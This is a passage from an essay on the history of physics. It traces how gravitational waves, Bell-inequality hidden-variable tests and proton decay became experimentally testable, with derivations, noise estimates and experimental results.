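Physicists largely settled this in January 1957 at a conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. General relativity was then neglected. Braginskii and Rudenko (1970) count only three classical experimental tests of it before about 1960 in *Relativistic Gravitational Experiments*. Rickles (2011) writes in *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context* that Samuel Goudsmit had recently proposed barring papers on the subject from the *Physical Review*, and that physicist John Wheeler had to intervene.

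At the conference Felix Pirani showed how to describe a wave's effect without relying on coordinates. Two free masses some distance apart accelerate relative to each other, in proportion to the curvature of space-time and to the distance between them. For a simple wave, a mass at distance l from another moves by

x = ½ × h × l

Richard Feynman argued that gravitational waves carry energy. He wrote out the argument for the conference report, reprinted as *An Expanded Version of the Remarks by R.P. Feynman* (2011). In his thought experiment, a stick is fixed to one mass and touches another. As a wave passes, the second mass moves back and forth and rubs against the stick, and the friction produces heat. The energy for that heat must come from the wave. Physicists usually tell a version in which beads slide on a sticky rod.

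Someone had objected that the wave might stretch the stick too, so that nothing would rub. Feynman answered that the mass moves in proportion to its distance from the centre. He concluded that the stick could not keep up with it, because the stick would have to stretch by the same fraction everywhere, including at the centre, where atoms keep their normal size.

According to *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016), the argument convinced most of the audience, including Hermann Bondi, who had been sceptical and soon published his own version. It did not settle whether double stars emit gravitational waves. Bondi thought it possible that masses a person waves about emit them but stars falling freely around each other do not. Physicists argued about the emission formula into the 1970s, but they already knew to look for a change in the distance between free masses.

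### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland was in the audience at Chapel Hill and later built the first detectors. Each was a heavy aluminium cylinder that would vibrate if a wave arrived near its natural frequency of about 1,660 hertz (cycles per second). In 1969 Weber reported that two cylinders 1,000 kilometres apart had vibrated at the same time more often than chance would explain. He attributed the pulses to sources near the centre of our galaxy.

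The signals Weber reported were implausibly strong. In *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna*, Weiss (1972) calculated that if the sources radiated equally in all directions, each pulse would carry energy equivalent to a fortieth of the Sun's mass. Weber reported about one pulse a day, and at that rate the galaxy would convert all its known mass into gravitational waves within ten billion years.

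Other groups then built similar bars. *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (Physics Today, 1973) reported that Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had found no signals in 18 days of data, and that Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs had found none in three months. Tyson's bar responded at 710 hertz, so it could have missed a source that emitted only at Weber's frequency. But Garwin and Levine had tuned theirs to 1,695 hertz, close to Weber's frequency, and Weber thought the sources emitted over a broad band. By the late 1970s most physicists had rejected his claim, though he defended it until his death in 2000.

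The failed replications did not count against general relativity, because the theory predicts a wave's strength only for specified masses and motions. The other experimenters refuted Weber's claim that the sky held many extremely powerful sources.

### Weiss's design

Others had suggested from the early 1960s that an interferometer could detect gravitational waves. Weiss added an estimate of the noise, which distinguished his study from earlier papers on the idea, according to the abstract of the 2022 republication. He credited Pirani with the thought experiment behind the design, which he said had grown out of a seminar he taught to undergraduates.

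A half-silvered mirror splits a laser beam in two and sends the halves down two perpendicular arms. Mirrors hang at the ends of the arms, free to swing. The beams bounce back and forth many times, return, and recombine. If one arm becomes longer and the other shorter, the peaks of the two light waves no longer line up as before, and the brightness at the output changes. Light thus does the job of Feynman's stick. Each arm changes by ½hL, in opposite directions, so for arms of length L the difference changes by

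ΔL = h × L

Longer arms therefore give a larger signal. A bar cannot be much longer than the distance sound travels through it during one cycle of the wave. The limit for an interferometer depends instead on the speed of light, which is about 100,000 times greater than the speed of sound in a bar.

Weiss then listed everything he could think of that might move the mirrors or mimic a movement. He expressed each as the mean square of the false displacement per hertz of bandwidth, so that he could compare them directly. The most important comes from the laser itself. Photons arrive at random, so the brightness flickers even when the mirrors are still. The resulting noise is at least

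ħcλ / (4π × ε × P × b² × e^(−b(1−R)))

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, ε the fraction of photons that the detector registers, P the laser's power, b the number of passes along each arm, and R the fraction of light that a mirror reflects. A stronger laser reduces the noise. More passes also reduce it at first, but each reflection loses some light, so the noise is lowest at b = 2/(1−R), which is 400 passes for mirrors that reflect 99.5% of the light. With those mirrors and a half-watt laser, the noise is about 10⁻³³ square centimetres per hertz.

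Weiss's formulas and sample components give these sizes at two frequencies:

| Source of noise | At 100 Hz (cm²/Hz) | At 1,000 Hz (cm²/Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Random arrival of photons | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻³³ |
| Instability of the laser's frequency | at most 10⁻³⁴ | at most 10⁻³⁴ |
| Heat: swinging of the hanging masses | 10⁻³² | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Heat: vibrations inside the masses | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Fluctuating pressure of the laser light | 10⁻³⁸ | 10⁻⁴² |
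| Shaking of the ground | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Uneven heating of the remaining gas | 10⁻⁴⁹ | 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| Cosmic rays hitting the masses | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 10⁻⁵² |
| Changing gravity of the ground nearby | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| Electric fields | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Magnetic fields | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The photons are the main source of noise above about 200 hertz, and the swinging of the masses is the main source below that. Weiss also suggested remedies, such as hanging several suspensions in series to block more of the ground's shaking. Based on the magnetic estimate, he suggested that pulses in the Earth's magnetic field might have caused Weber's signals if the shielding was inadequate.

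He then calculated that, with arms one metre long, the signal from Weber's pulses would exceed the instrument's noise by a factor of about 100. He estimated that waves from the spinning neutron star in the Crab Nebula would have a strain of at most 2 × 10⁻²⁴. To look for them, he would need arms a kilometre long, better suspensions and about a day of data.

These figures also show how far his sample components fell short of what detectors eventually needed. A strain of 10⁻²¹ over a 4-kilometre arm changes its length relative to the other arm by

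10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

which is about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. The square of this is 1.6 × 10⁻³¹ square centimetres. Over a band of 100 hertz, Weiss's photon noise adds up to 10⁻³¹, almost as much as the signal, and between 50 and 150 hertz the swinging masses would contribute more than ten times that. So an instrument with these components would have missed such a wave, but his formulas told engineers which parts to improve and by roughly how much.

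These estimates made it possible to design the test. But Weiss did not estimate the effects of light scattered inside the instrument or of heat in the mirrors' coatings, both of which later became serious problems.

### A pulsar that loses energy

An indirect test came sooner. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a neutron star that emits regular radio pulses, in orbit around another star. Astronomers can reconstruct the orbit from the timing of the pulses. If the pair emits gravitational waves, it loses energy, the stars move closer together and each orbit takes slightly less time.

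Taylor announced in 1978 that the orbit was shrinking as the formula predicts. Weisberg and Huang (*Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, 2016) used 9,309 pulse arrival times gathered over more than thirty years and found that the orbit was shrinking at 0.9983 ± 0.0016 times the predicted rate. Before comparing the two rates, astronomers must correct for the acceleration of the pulsar and the Solar System within the galaxy, so the result also depends on a model of the galaxy.

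The pulsar was strong evidence that freely falling stars radiate, which Bondi had doubted. As in the recoil experiments on the neutrino, energy disappeared at the rate the theory required, but nobody had detected what carried it away. Most physicists found the pulsar convincing. A direct detection could still show the shape of the wave itself, which the pulsar could not.

### LIGO

Construction of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) began in 1994 at Hanford, Washington, with a second detector at Livingston, Louisiana. Each detector has arms four kilometres long. From 2002 to 2011, LIGO and other observatories searched for gravitational waves and found none. As with the bars, the lack of detections set limits on how strong and how common the sources could be, but did not contradict general relativity.

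The engineers then rebuilt the detectors, still broadly following Weiss's design. They sent 20 watts of laser light into the interferometer, where Weiss had assumed half a watt. They used mirrors of 40 kilograms instead of 10 and hung each from four pendulums in series. Between 100 and 300 hertz, the new instruments were three to five times as sensitive as the old ones. A detector that is three times as sensitive can detect sources three times as far away, so it covers 27 times the volume of space.

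On 14 September 2015, before the first official observing run began, a signal reached Livingston and, seven milliseconds later, Hanford. Abbott and colleagues (2016) reported in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* that the signal rose in frequency from 35 to 250 hertz, with a peak strain of 10⁻²¹. It matched the wave that general relativity predicts when black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses spiral together and merge. The merger left a black hole of about 62 solar masses and radiated the other three as gravitational waves.

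Reines and Cowan could check their neutrino signal against the rate when the reactor was off. Nobody can switch off gravitational waves or shield a detector from them. The LIGO team instead shifted the data from one site in time by much more than the ten milliseconds a wave could take to travel between the sites, so any matching signals in the shifted data had to be coincidences. By repeating this with many shifts, they estimated that noise would produce such a strong match less than once in 203,000 years. They also checked the seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors at each site, and found no disturbance large enough to explain more than 6% of the signal.

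### Hawking's area theorem

The same instruments made a second prediction testable. In 1971 Stephen Hawking proved that the total area of black hole horizons, the surfaces from which nothing can escape, cannot decrease. For a black hole of mass m, the area is

A = 8π × (Gm/c²)² × (1 + √(1 − χ²))

where χ measures its spin, from 0 to 1. The theorem limits how much energy a merger can release. If two black holes of mass m do not spin, the area of each is proportional to m², so the final mass must be at least √2 × m. They can therefore radiate at most 29% of their combined mass.

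On 14 January 2025 LIGO recorded GW250114, a merger much like the one in 2015 but about three times as clear. In *GW250114*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) used the signal to test the theorem. The standard models of a merger already obey the theorem, so using them to analyse the whole signal would have assumed the result. The researchers therefore discarded the data from about 14 milliseconds before the peak to 3.5 milliseconds after it. They calculated the masses and spins of the two original black holes from the earlier part. The new black hole vibrates briefly after the merger, and they calculated its mass and spin from the frequency of the vibration and how quickly it died away.

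They found that the area had increased, with a significance of 4.4 standard deviations, compared with only about two in similar analyses of the 2015 event. The area grew from roughly 240,000 to 370,000 square kilometres, based on the masses and spins that best fit the whole signal. Because this increase is so large, the test would have revealed only a gross violation.

Since the theorem is mathematical, observation can only show whether its premises hold for real black holes. Hawking assumed that general relativity is correct and that matter meets a certain condition on its energy. Abac and colleagues also assumed that general relativity describes the black holes well before and after the merger, because they could not otherwise convert a vibration into an area. If the area had seemed to shrink, they would not have known which assumption was wrong.

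### When did the waves become testable?

General relativity already implied gravitational waves in 1916, so an observation could in principle have contradicted the prediction, and no law of nature ruled out the experiment. But until 1957 physicists had good reason to doubt both points, because they disagreed about what the theory implied. Feynman's argument gave them reason to think the test was physically possible.

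When the test could first be designed depends on the strength of the waves it had to detect. Weber had a workable design for very strong waves by about 1960, but the best date for waves as weak as theorists had reason to expect is 1972. The indirect test became feasible in 1974, when Hulse and Taylor found their pulsar, because the radio telescope already existed. The direct test became feasible in 2015. The same instruments made a weak test of Hawking's theorem feasible that year and a much stronger one feasible in 2025.

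General relativity was falsifiable from the start, so none of these dates changed its status by Popper's criterion. It had passed a test in 1919, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight by the Sun. But the dates mattered a great deal for whether gravitational waves were worth pursuing. In 1955 Goudsmit could reasonably complain that relativists produced papers and few experiments. After 1972 a funding agency could get specific figures for the power, mass and length a detector needed. It still could not learn how often a detectable wave would arrive, because that depended on the number of pairs of black holes in the universe, which nobody knew.

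## Hidden variables and Bell's theorem: when the missing piece was a prediction

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of the possible results of a measurement. A hidden-variable theory adds properties of the particles that quantum mechanics leaves out and that help determine the results. For about thirty years most physicists thought that no experiment could show whether such properties exist. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that a large class of hidden-variable theories must disagree with quantum mechanics about some measurements. Experimenters first tested these conflicting predictions in 1972, with equipment much like what other laboratories already had, and nearly all the results since then have contradicted the theories in that class.

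### The argument of 1935

Two particles are entangled if quantum mechanics gives them a joint state that links their properties but gives neither particle a complete state of its own. In *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?*, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (1935) considered a pair whose separation and total momentum are both definite. Anyone who measures either the position or the momentum of the first particle can work out the same property of the second.

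The argument needs two more premises. The first is that if someone can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the particle, then something real corresponds to that quantity. The second is that measuring one particle does not disturb another far away. It follows that the second particle has both a definite position and a definite momentum. Quantum mechanics does not allow a particle to have both, so Einstein and his colleagues concluded that the theory's description of the particle is incomplete.

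Niels Bohr objected that nobody can carry out both measurements on the same particle. *Bell's theorem* (Clauser and Shimony, 1978) traces the disagreement to the words "can predict". The argument works if it is enough that the experimenter could have chosen the apparatus needed for the prediction, but fails if that apparatus must already be in place. Clauser and Shimony think that anyone who believes particles have properties of their own should accept the first reading.

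In 1951 the physicist David Bohm restated the argument with a property that has only two possible values. Most experiments use the polarization of light. A photon that meets a polarizer either passes through or does not, and in a suitably entangled pair the two photons always do the same thing when their polarizers are parallel. The obvious explanation is that the photons left their source with matching instructions, which would be hidden variables.

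### Angels on the point of a needle

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that hidden variables were impossible. Bohm produced a counterexample in 1952, a theory in which every particle always has a definite position and a wave steers it. Von Neumann's proof relied on an assumption that such a theory need not satisfy. But Bohm's theory predicted the same observations as ordinary quantum mechanics, so it seemed to confirm that there was nothing to test.

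Pauli called the theory "artificial metaphysics". In a 1954 letter to Max Born, he repeated the physicist Otto Stern's remark that worrying about whether something exists when nobody can know anything about it is as pointless as asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle (quoted in Reinhold Bertlmann's *Bell's Universe*, 2016). Pauli had asked experimenters in 1930 how they might find the neutrino, but he saw nothing for them to look for in this theory.

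*Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) shows how common this view was. In a widely used textbook first published in 1958, Albert Messiah told students that further observations could no longer decide the controversy, which now belonged to the philosophy of science. At a 1957 conference, Fritz Bopp, who was himself working on an alternative interpretation, said the participants had been doing metaphysics, not physics.

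The physicists who said this had a weak reason. Bohm's theory gave the same prediction as quantum mechanics for every observation, and they assumed that any other serious hidden-variable theory would too, though nobody had proved it.

One hidden-variable theory did make a prediction of its own. In 1966 Bohm and Jeffrey Bub suggested that hidden variables take about 10⁻¹³ seconds to settle after a measurement, and that a second measurement within that time might give results that quantum mechanics does not predict. Costas Papaliolios at Harvard measured the polarization of photons twice in quick succession and found no such effect. Bohm replied that the figure was only a guess. Papaliolios answered that if a theory did not state a time, its defenders could always answer a failed test by proposing a shorter one, much as early atomists could propose smaller atoms.

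### Deriving the limit

Bell had admired Bohm's theory since 1952 but had found little encouragement to work on it. When he began his doctorate in Birmingham, he offered to give a talk on either the foundations of quantum theory or particle accelerators, and his supervisor, Rudolf Peierls, chose accelerators. Bell returned to the foundations about ten years later and noticed that in Bohm's theory the result of a measurement on one particle can depend on the setting of the apparatus that measures the other, however far away it is. He wondered whether every hidden-variable theory that agrees with quantum mechanics must have this feature, and in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (Bell, 1964) he proved that it must.

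Bell's first proof assumed perfectly correlated particles, which no real apparatus produces. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a version for real experiments, now known by their initials as the CHSH inequality. Suppose that two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each receive one particle of a pair. Each chooses one of two settings, 0 or 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. Let λ stand for all the hidden variables of the pair. The proof needs two assumptions:

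- Locality: Alice's result may depend on λ and on her own setting, but not on Bob's setting or result, and the same holds for Bob.
- Freedom of choice: the settings are statistically independent of λ.

For a given λ, let A₀ and A₁ be the results that Alice would get at her two settings, and B₀ and B₁ the results that Bob would get. Then

A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁)

B₀ and B₁ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on any one pair. But since their settings are independent of λ, the pairs that they measure at each combination of settings are a fair sample of all the pairs. If E₀₀ is the average product when both choose setting 0, and so on, it follows that

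S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁ lies between −2 and 2

The limit of 2 also holds if λ fixes only the probabilities of the results, because A₀ and the others are then averages between −1 and +1. Bell's theorem therefore does not depend on determinism, as Del Santo and Gisin (2026) point out in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*.

For entangled photons, quantum mechanics predicts E = cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the polarizers. Suppose that Alice's settings are 0° and 45° and Bob's are 22.5° and −22.5°. Three of the combinations differ by 22.5° and the fourth, in which both choose setting 1, by 67.5°. So

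S = 3 × cos 45° − cos 135° = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

A simple local theory shows why the choice of angles matters. Suppose that each pair leaves its source with a shared hidden direction, and that a photon passes a polarizer if this direction is within 45° of the polarizer's axis. If the hidden directions are spread evenly, the averages are as follows:

| Angle between polarizers | E in quantum mechanics | E in the simple local theory |
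|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5° | −0.71 | −0.50 |
| 90° | −1 | −1 |

This local theory gives S = 2, exactly at the limit. Someone who measured only at 0°, 45° and 90° could not tell it from quantum mechanics.

### The equipment was already there

Bell's paper received fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, according to Garisto (2022). Clauser, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, and Shimony, a philosopher and physicist in Boston, came across it independently. Both looked for an earlier experiment that might have tested its prediction.

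Two experiments came close to testing Bell's theorem. In 1950 Chien-Shiung Wu and Irving Shaknov measured pairs of gamma rays from annihilating electrons and positrons. No good polarizers exist for gamma rays, so they had to infer the polarization from how the rays scattered. This method is so imprecise that even perfect agreement with quantum mechanics could not have ruled out local hidden variables. In 1967 Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley measured pairs of visible photons from calcium atoms. They presented the experiment as an illustration of Einstein's 1935 argument, but they did not know of Bell's paper and set their polarizers only at 0° and 90°.

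Physicists could have tested local hidden-variable theories earlier than they did. Freedman (1972), in *Experimental Test of Local Hidden-Variable Theories*, a doctoral thesis on the first such test, lists earlier experiments that counted pairs of photons from single atoms. The earliest dates from 1955, and all of them depended on the photomultiplier, a detector that engineers had developed over the previous fifteen years or so. Freedman also compares how quickly the experiments gathered useful data. By those figures, Kocher and Commins's apparatus would have needed 25 to 50 times as long as Freedman's to reach the same precision. With better polarizers, it could have given a result three standard deviations beyond Bell's limit in two to three months of continuous counting, which would have been tedious but possible. It is less clear whether the detectors of 1955 were good enough.

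In 1967 a laboratory had nearly everything it needed for a test, except a reason to turn the polarizers to 22.5°. Astronomers in Comte's day also had the right instruments, but they were missing a fact about nature. Bell's proof required no new facts, only a few lines of algebra and predictions that physicists had been able to calculate since the 1920s.

Local hidden-variable theories had been falsifiable all along by Popper's criterion, because some possible observations contradicted them, although nobody knew which. Messiah was therefore wrong about the local theories when he wrote that no observation could settle the matter, but he could not have learned this from the physics of the day.

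### The first tests

Clauser moved to Berkeley, where Commins thought repeating his own experiment was pointless. Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser, persuaded Commins to let a doctoral student, Stuart Freedman, work on it. Clauser hoped to overthrow quantum mechanics, but Shimony put the odds at a million to one in its favour.

In the experiment, which Freedman and Clauser (1972) also described in an article with the same title as the thesis, a lamp excited a beam of calcium atoms. Some of the atoms then emitted a green photon and, a few billionths of a second later, a violet one. On each side the light passed through a polarizer made of ten tilted glass sheets to a photomultiplier. These polarizers show only whether a photon passes, so the experimenters compared the rate of paired detections, R, with the rate R₀ when they removed both polarizers. For this arrangement, local hidden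 variables require that

δ = |R(22.5°) − R(67.5°)| / R₀ − ¼ ≤ 0

In about 200 hours of counting, they found ratios of 0.400 at 22.5° and 0.100 at 67.5°. These give δ = 0.050 ± 0.008, six standard deviations above the limit. Quantum mechanics predicted 0.051 for their imperfect polarizers.

At Harvard, Holt and Francis Pipkin got the opposite result with mercury atoms. Their data satisfied the inequality and disagreed with quantum mechanics. They suspected a mistake, could not find it, and never published. In 1976 Clauser repeated their experiment, and Edward Fry and Randall Thompson did another with mercury. Both results agreed with quantum mechanics. Clauser and Shimony suspected that strain in the glass bulb holding the mercury vapour at Harvard had altered the photons' polarization.

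Freire shows that trust in quantum mechanics led physicists to doubt the Harvard result. But there was also reason to doubt it without that trust, because many apparatus faults weaken correlations, and a weakened correlation satisfies the inequality. Freedman points out that faults are much less likely to produce a violation. An auxiliary assumption about glass could therefore explain the Harvard data more easily than the Berkeley data.

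Clauser never obtained a professorship, which *The Laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics 2022. Some personal memories* (2023) attributes to his experiment. When Alain Aspect, then a young French physicist, visited Bell to propose a better test, Bell first asked whether Aspect had a permanent position.

In July 1982, Aspect, Grangier and Roger reported a test in *Experimental Realization of Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen-Bohm Gedankenexperiment* that used polarizers to send each photon one way or the other, so that both results registered as detections. This let them calculate S directly. They found 2.697 ± 0.015, where quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 for their apparatus.

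### Two loopholes

These experiments left two ways for a defender of local hidden variables to explain the results.

The detection loophole arises because detectors miss most of the photons. In Freedman and Clauser's experiment each one registered fewer than two in a thousand. Experimenters had to assume that the pairs they detected were a fair sample of all the pairs. But the hidden variables might also determine whether a detector responds, and pairs that would have kept S low might go unrecorded. If each detector registers a fraction η of the particles, a local theory can reach

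S = 4/η − 2

among the pairs that both detectors register, up to the largest conceivable value of 4. To rule out such a theory with S = 2.83, η must exceed 83%, as Anupam Garg and David Mermin showed in 1987. Philippe Eberhard later found that less strongly entangled pairs lower the requirement to two thirds.

The locality loophole arises if Alice's setting could influence Bob's result through some unknown signal. Experimenters can close it by choosing the settings so late that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not arrive in time. Aspect, Dalibard and Roger (1982), in *Experimental Test of Bell's Inequalities Using Time-Varying Analyzers*, used ultrasonic waves in water to switch the light between two polarizers on each side. The switches changed about every 10 nanoseconds, and light needed 40 nanoseconds to travel from one side to the other. The result exceeded Bell's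 limit by five standard deviations. But the switches followed a regular rhythm, so the settings were predictable and could, in principle, still have influenced the photons' behavior.

In 1998 Gregor Weihs and colleagues in Innsbruck chose the settings at random, with detectors 400 metres apart, but missed most of the photons. In 2001 Mary Rowe and colleagues in Colorado detected nearly every particle in a test with two beryllium ions, but the ions were only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart. A local theory could be consistent with all of these experiments only if different loopholes applied in different laboratories. Most physicists found that hard to believe, but no single experiment had excluded it.

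### Closing both at once

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes in one experiment at Delft in the Netherlands. They used two electrons, each trapped in a diamond, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart. Each electron emitted a photon, which travelled through an optical fibre to a third laboratory between them. A trial could count only if the detectors there recorded the pattern of arrivals that showed the electrons were entangled. This happened about six times in every billion attempts. Losing a photon therefore prevented a trial, and every trial that counted gave a result on both sides.

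Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the electrons. Within that time, each side generated a random setting, rotated the electron's spin accordingly, and read it out.

The team ran 245 trials in 220 hours and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. A trial counted as a success if the two results were equal, except when both settings were 1, in which case the results had to be opposite. Under any local theory, the expected number of successes is at most three quarters of the trials, or about 184, but the team observed 196. The probability of at least 196 successes under a local theory is at most 3.9%, even if the devices' behavior could depend on earlier trials.

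On its own that is weak evidence, since physicists usually demand odds of millions to one before they announce a discovery. Within three months, groups in Vienna and Boulder, Colorado, supported the result with experiments that closed both loopholes using photons and highly efficient detectors. The Vienna group put the probability that a local theory could explain its data at less than 1 in 10³⁰. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports a second run at Delft that also supported the result, with a value of 2.35 ± 0.18.

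### What the experiments refuted

The inequality follows from locality and freedom of choice together, so the experiments show that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

Bohm's theory gives up locality, so the experiments don't rule it out. Its particles have definite positions at all times, and changing a measurement setting on one side immediately affects the particle on the other, though nobody can use this to send a message. Bell remarked that this resolves the 1935 paradox "in the way which Einstein would have liked least". It is still an open question whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. Like early atomism, the claim that they do rules out no observations until someone adds further assumptions. Physicists could test hidden variables once they had added locality, and they refuted only the combination.

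Giving up freedom of choice instead means supposing that something in the past fixed both the hidden variables and the settings in exactly the way needed to reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. The Delft data exclude this only if the link arose less than 690 nanoseconds before the devices recorded the settings. In 2018 a group led by Anton Zeilinger used light from distant quasars to choose the settings, so any such link would have to be more than seven billion years old. A defender can always place the link earlier, even at the beginning of the universe. Hensen and colleagues concede that no experiment can exclude every theory of this kind, because nobody can prove when a random choice came into existence. The derivation also assumes that each measurement has a single result that is a fact for everyone, which comes up again in the case of Wigner's friend.

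In 2022 Clauser, Aspect and Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. Del Santo and Gisin, who reviewed the field in October 2026, consider it beyond reasonable doubt that no local hidden-variable theory describes nature, but report that physicists still disagree on why. They dislike the common statement that the experiments refuted "local realism", because it suggests that one could save locality by giving up a separate assumption called realism.

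Their review is mainly about newer theorems that make other combinations of assumptions testable. One concerns three observers in a triangle, with a separate source of particles on each side. The observers never choose a setting, so the proof does not need freedom of choice. It assumes instead that the sources are independent. Another theorem concerns hidden influences that travel faster than light but at a finite speed. If the predictions of quantum mechanics hold in experiments with more than two particles, such influences would let people send messages faster than light, whatever their finite speed. A defender therefore cannot keep the influences hidden by supposing a higher speed.

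## Proton decay and supersymmetry: predictions that moved as the instruments improved

Physicists who cannot yet test a theory often ask critics to wait for better equipment. Waiting worked for the neutrino and gravitational waves, but less well for proton decay. In 1974 theorists predicted that protons, the positively charged particles in every atomic nucleus, break up after about 10³⁰ years on average. Experimenters built detectors large enough to check this and found no decays. By then theorists had newer models in which protons live longer.

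Supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a partner, has a similar history. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva to produce these partners. It has produced none so far, and many supporters now think the partners are heavier than they had expected. If supporters revise a prediction beyond the reach of instruments each time the instruments improve, waiting for better ones may never settle whether the theory is right.

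### Why a proton might decay

Ordinary matter consists of quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, and leptons, which include electrons and neutrinos. The Standard Model is the accepted theory of these particles and of all the forces between them except gravity. In this theory, quarks do not turn into leptons at any observable rate, so the proton, which is the lightest particle made of three quarks, has nothing to decay into.

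Grand unified theories treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as forms of a single force. The three differ less in strength at higher energies, and theorists can calculate roughly the energy at which their strengths would become equal. These theories also place quarks and leptons in the same families, so one must be able to turn into the other. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest theory of this kind, SU(5), in 1974. It contains a very heavy particle, the X boson, which can turn two of the proton's quarks into a positron and an antiquark. The antiquark joins the remaining quark to form a neutral pion, so the proton decays into a positron and a pion.

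In the units that particle physicists use, the proton's lifetime is roughly

τ ≈ M⁴ / (α² × m⁵)

where M is the mass of the X boson, m the mass of the proton and α the strength of the unified force. Georgi, Helen Quinn and Steven Weinberg estimated M in 1974 from the energy at which the forces seemed to meet. Particle physicists give masses as energies, in billions of electronvolts (GeV), and a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV. For an X boson between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ GeV, the lifetime comes out near 10³⁰ years.

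The predicted proton lifetime depends on the fourth power of the mass M, so an error of a factor of two in M changes the lifetime by a factor of 16. Early versions gave 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ years, according to *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011). A generous later estimate, in *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link*, allowed at most 10³² years. The prediction was therefore uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, but it had an upper limit.

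### Counting protons

The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, so experimenters have to watch a great many protons at once to detect proton decay. Senjanović (2009), in *Proton decay and grand unification*, recalls Maurice Goldhaber's remark that we feel in our bones that protons live long. If they lived less than about 10¹⁸ years, the radiation from their decay inside our bodies would kill us. In the 1950s Frederick Reines raised the lower limit on the lifetime to 10²¹ years by experiment.

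Water is a cheap source of protons. A tank of 22,500 tonnes holds about 7.5 × 10³² molecules with ten protons each, or 7.5 × 10³³ protons. The number of decays per year is

decays per year = number of protons / lifetime

If the proton's lifetime were 10³⁰ years, 7,500 protons would decay in the tank every year. If it were 10³⁴ years, there would be 0.75 decays a year, and the detector would miss some of those.

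To test the SU(5) prediction, experimenters built detectors in mines and tunnels in India, Japan, Europe and the United States, where they were shielded from cosmic rays. The team running the Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven detector (IMB), a water tank in an Ohio salt mine, reported in 1983 on the first 80 days of data from 3,300 tonnes of water. If protons lived 10³⁰ years, about 240 of them would have decayed in that time. The team found no decay into a positron and a pion and put the lifetime for this decay above 6.5 × 10³¹ years. Kamiokande, a similar detector in a Japanese mine, found none either. The limits passed 10³² years, and by about 1986 physicists considered the simplest SU(5) model excluded (Hisano 2022, *Proton Decay in SUSY GUTs*).

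Kamiokande's successor, Super-Kamiokande, started in 1996 with 50,000 tonnes of water, though this search originally used only the innermost 22,500 tonnes. The positron and the two gamma rays from the pion would produce rings of light on the walls. The experimenters look for events in which the particles' combined energy and momentum, calculated from the rings, match those of a proton nearly at rest. Neutrinos from the atmosphere occasionally produce the same pattern.

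In its latest search for this decay, the Super-Kamiokande Collaboration (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, used data from 1996 to 2018 and found no candidates, where it had expected 0.59 from neutrinos. The limit follows from a short calculation. If a detector should record 2.3 decays on average, the chance that it records none is e^(−2.3), or 10%. Finding none therefore rules out, with 90% confidence, any lifetime short enough to give more than 2.3:

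τ > (number of protons × years × share detected) / 2.3

The team had accumulated 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years, and in simulations the detector picked up about 37% of the decays. So

τ > 1.5 × 10³⁵ × 0.37 / 2.3 ≈ 2.4 × 10³⁴ years

which is the limit that the collaboration published. Its newer searches for other decays have also found nothing beyond the expected background. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, looked for decays that produce two pions, and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton and a massless invisible particle* (2026) covers decays in which one product escapes unseen.

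Hyper-Kamiokande, now under construction nearby, should start taking data in 2028 with about 190,000 usable tonnes (Shinoda, 2026, *Outer Detector of Hyper-Kamiokande*). It will need only about two and a half years to match Super-Kamiokande's 22 years of data. Assuming a second tank is added after six years, Hisano gives its reach as a proton lifetime of 7.9 × 10³⁴ years after ten years of running and 1.3 × 10³⁵ years after twenty. *The Hyper-Kamiokande experiment* (Abe, Adrich and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement over current searches at two orders of magnitude. That looks too optimistic, because twenty years of data from the first tank alone would be only about eight times what Super-Kamiokande used for its 2020 limit.

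### Supersymmetry and the Higgs mass

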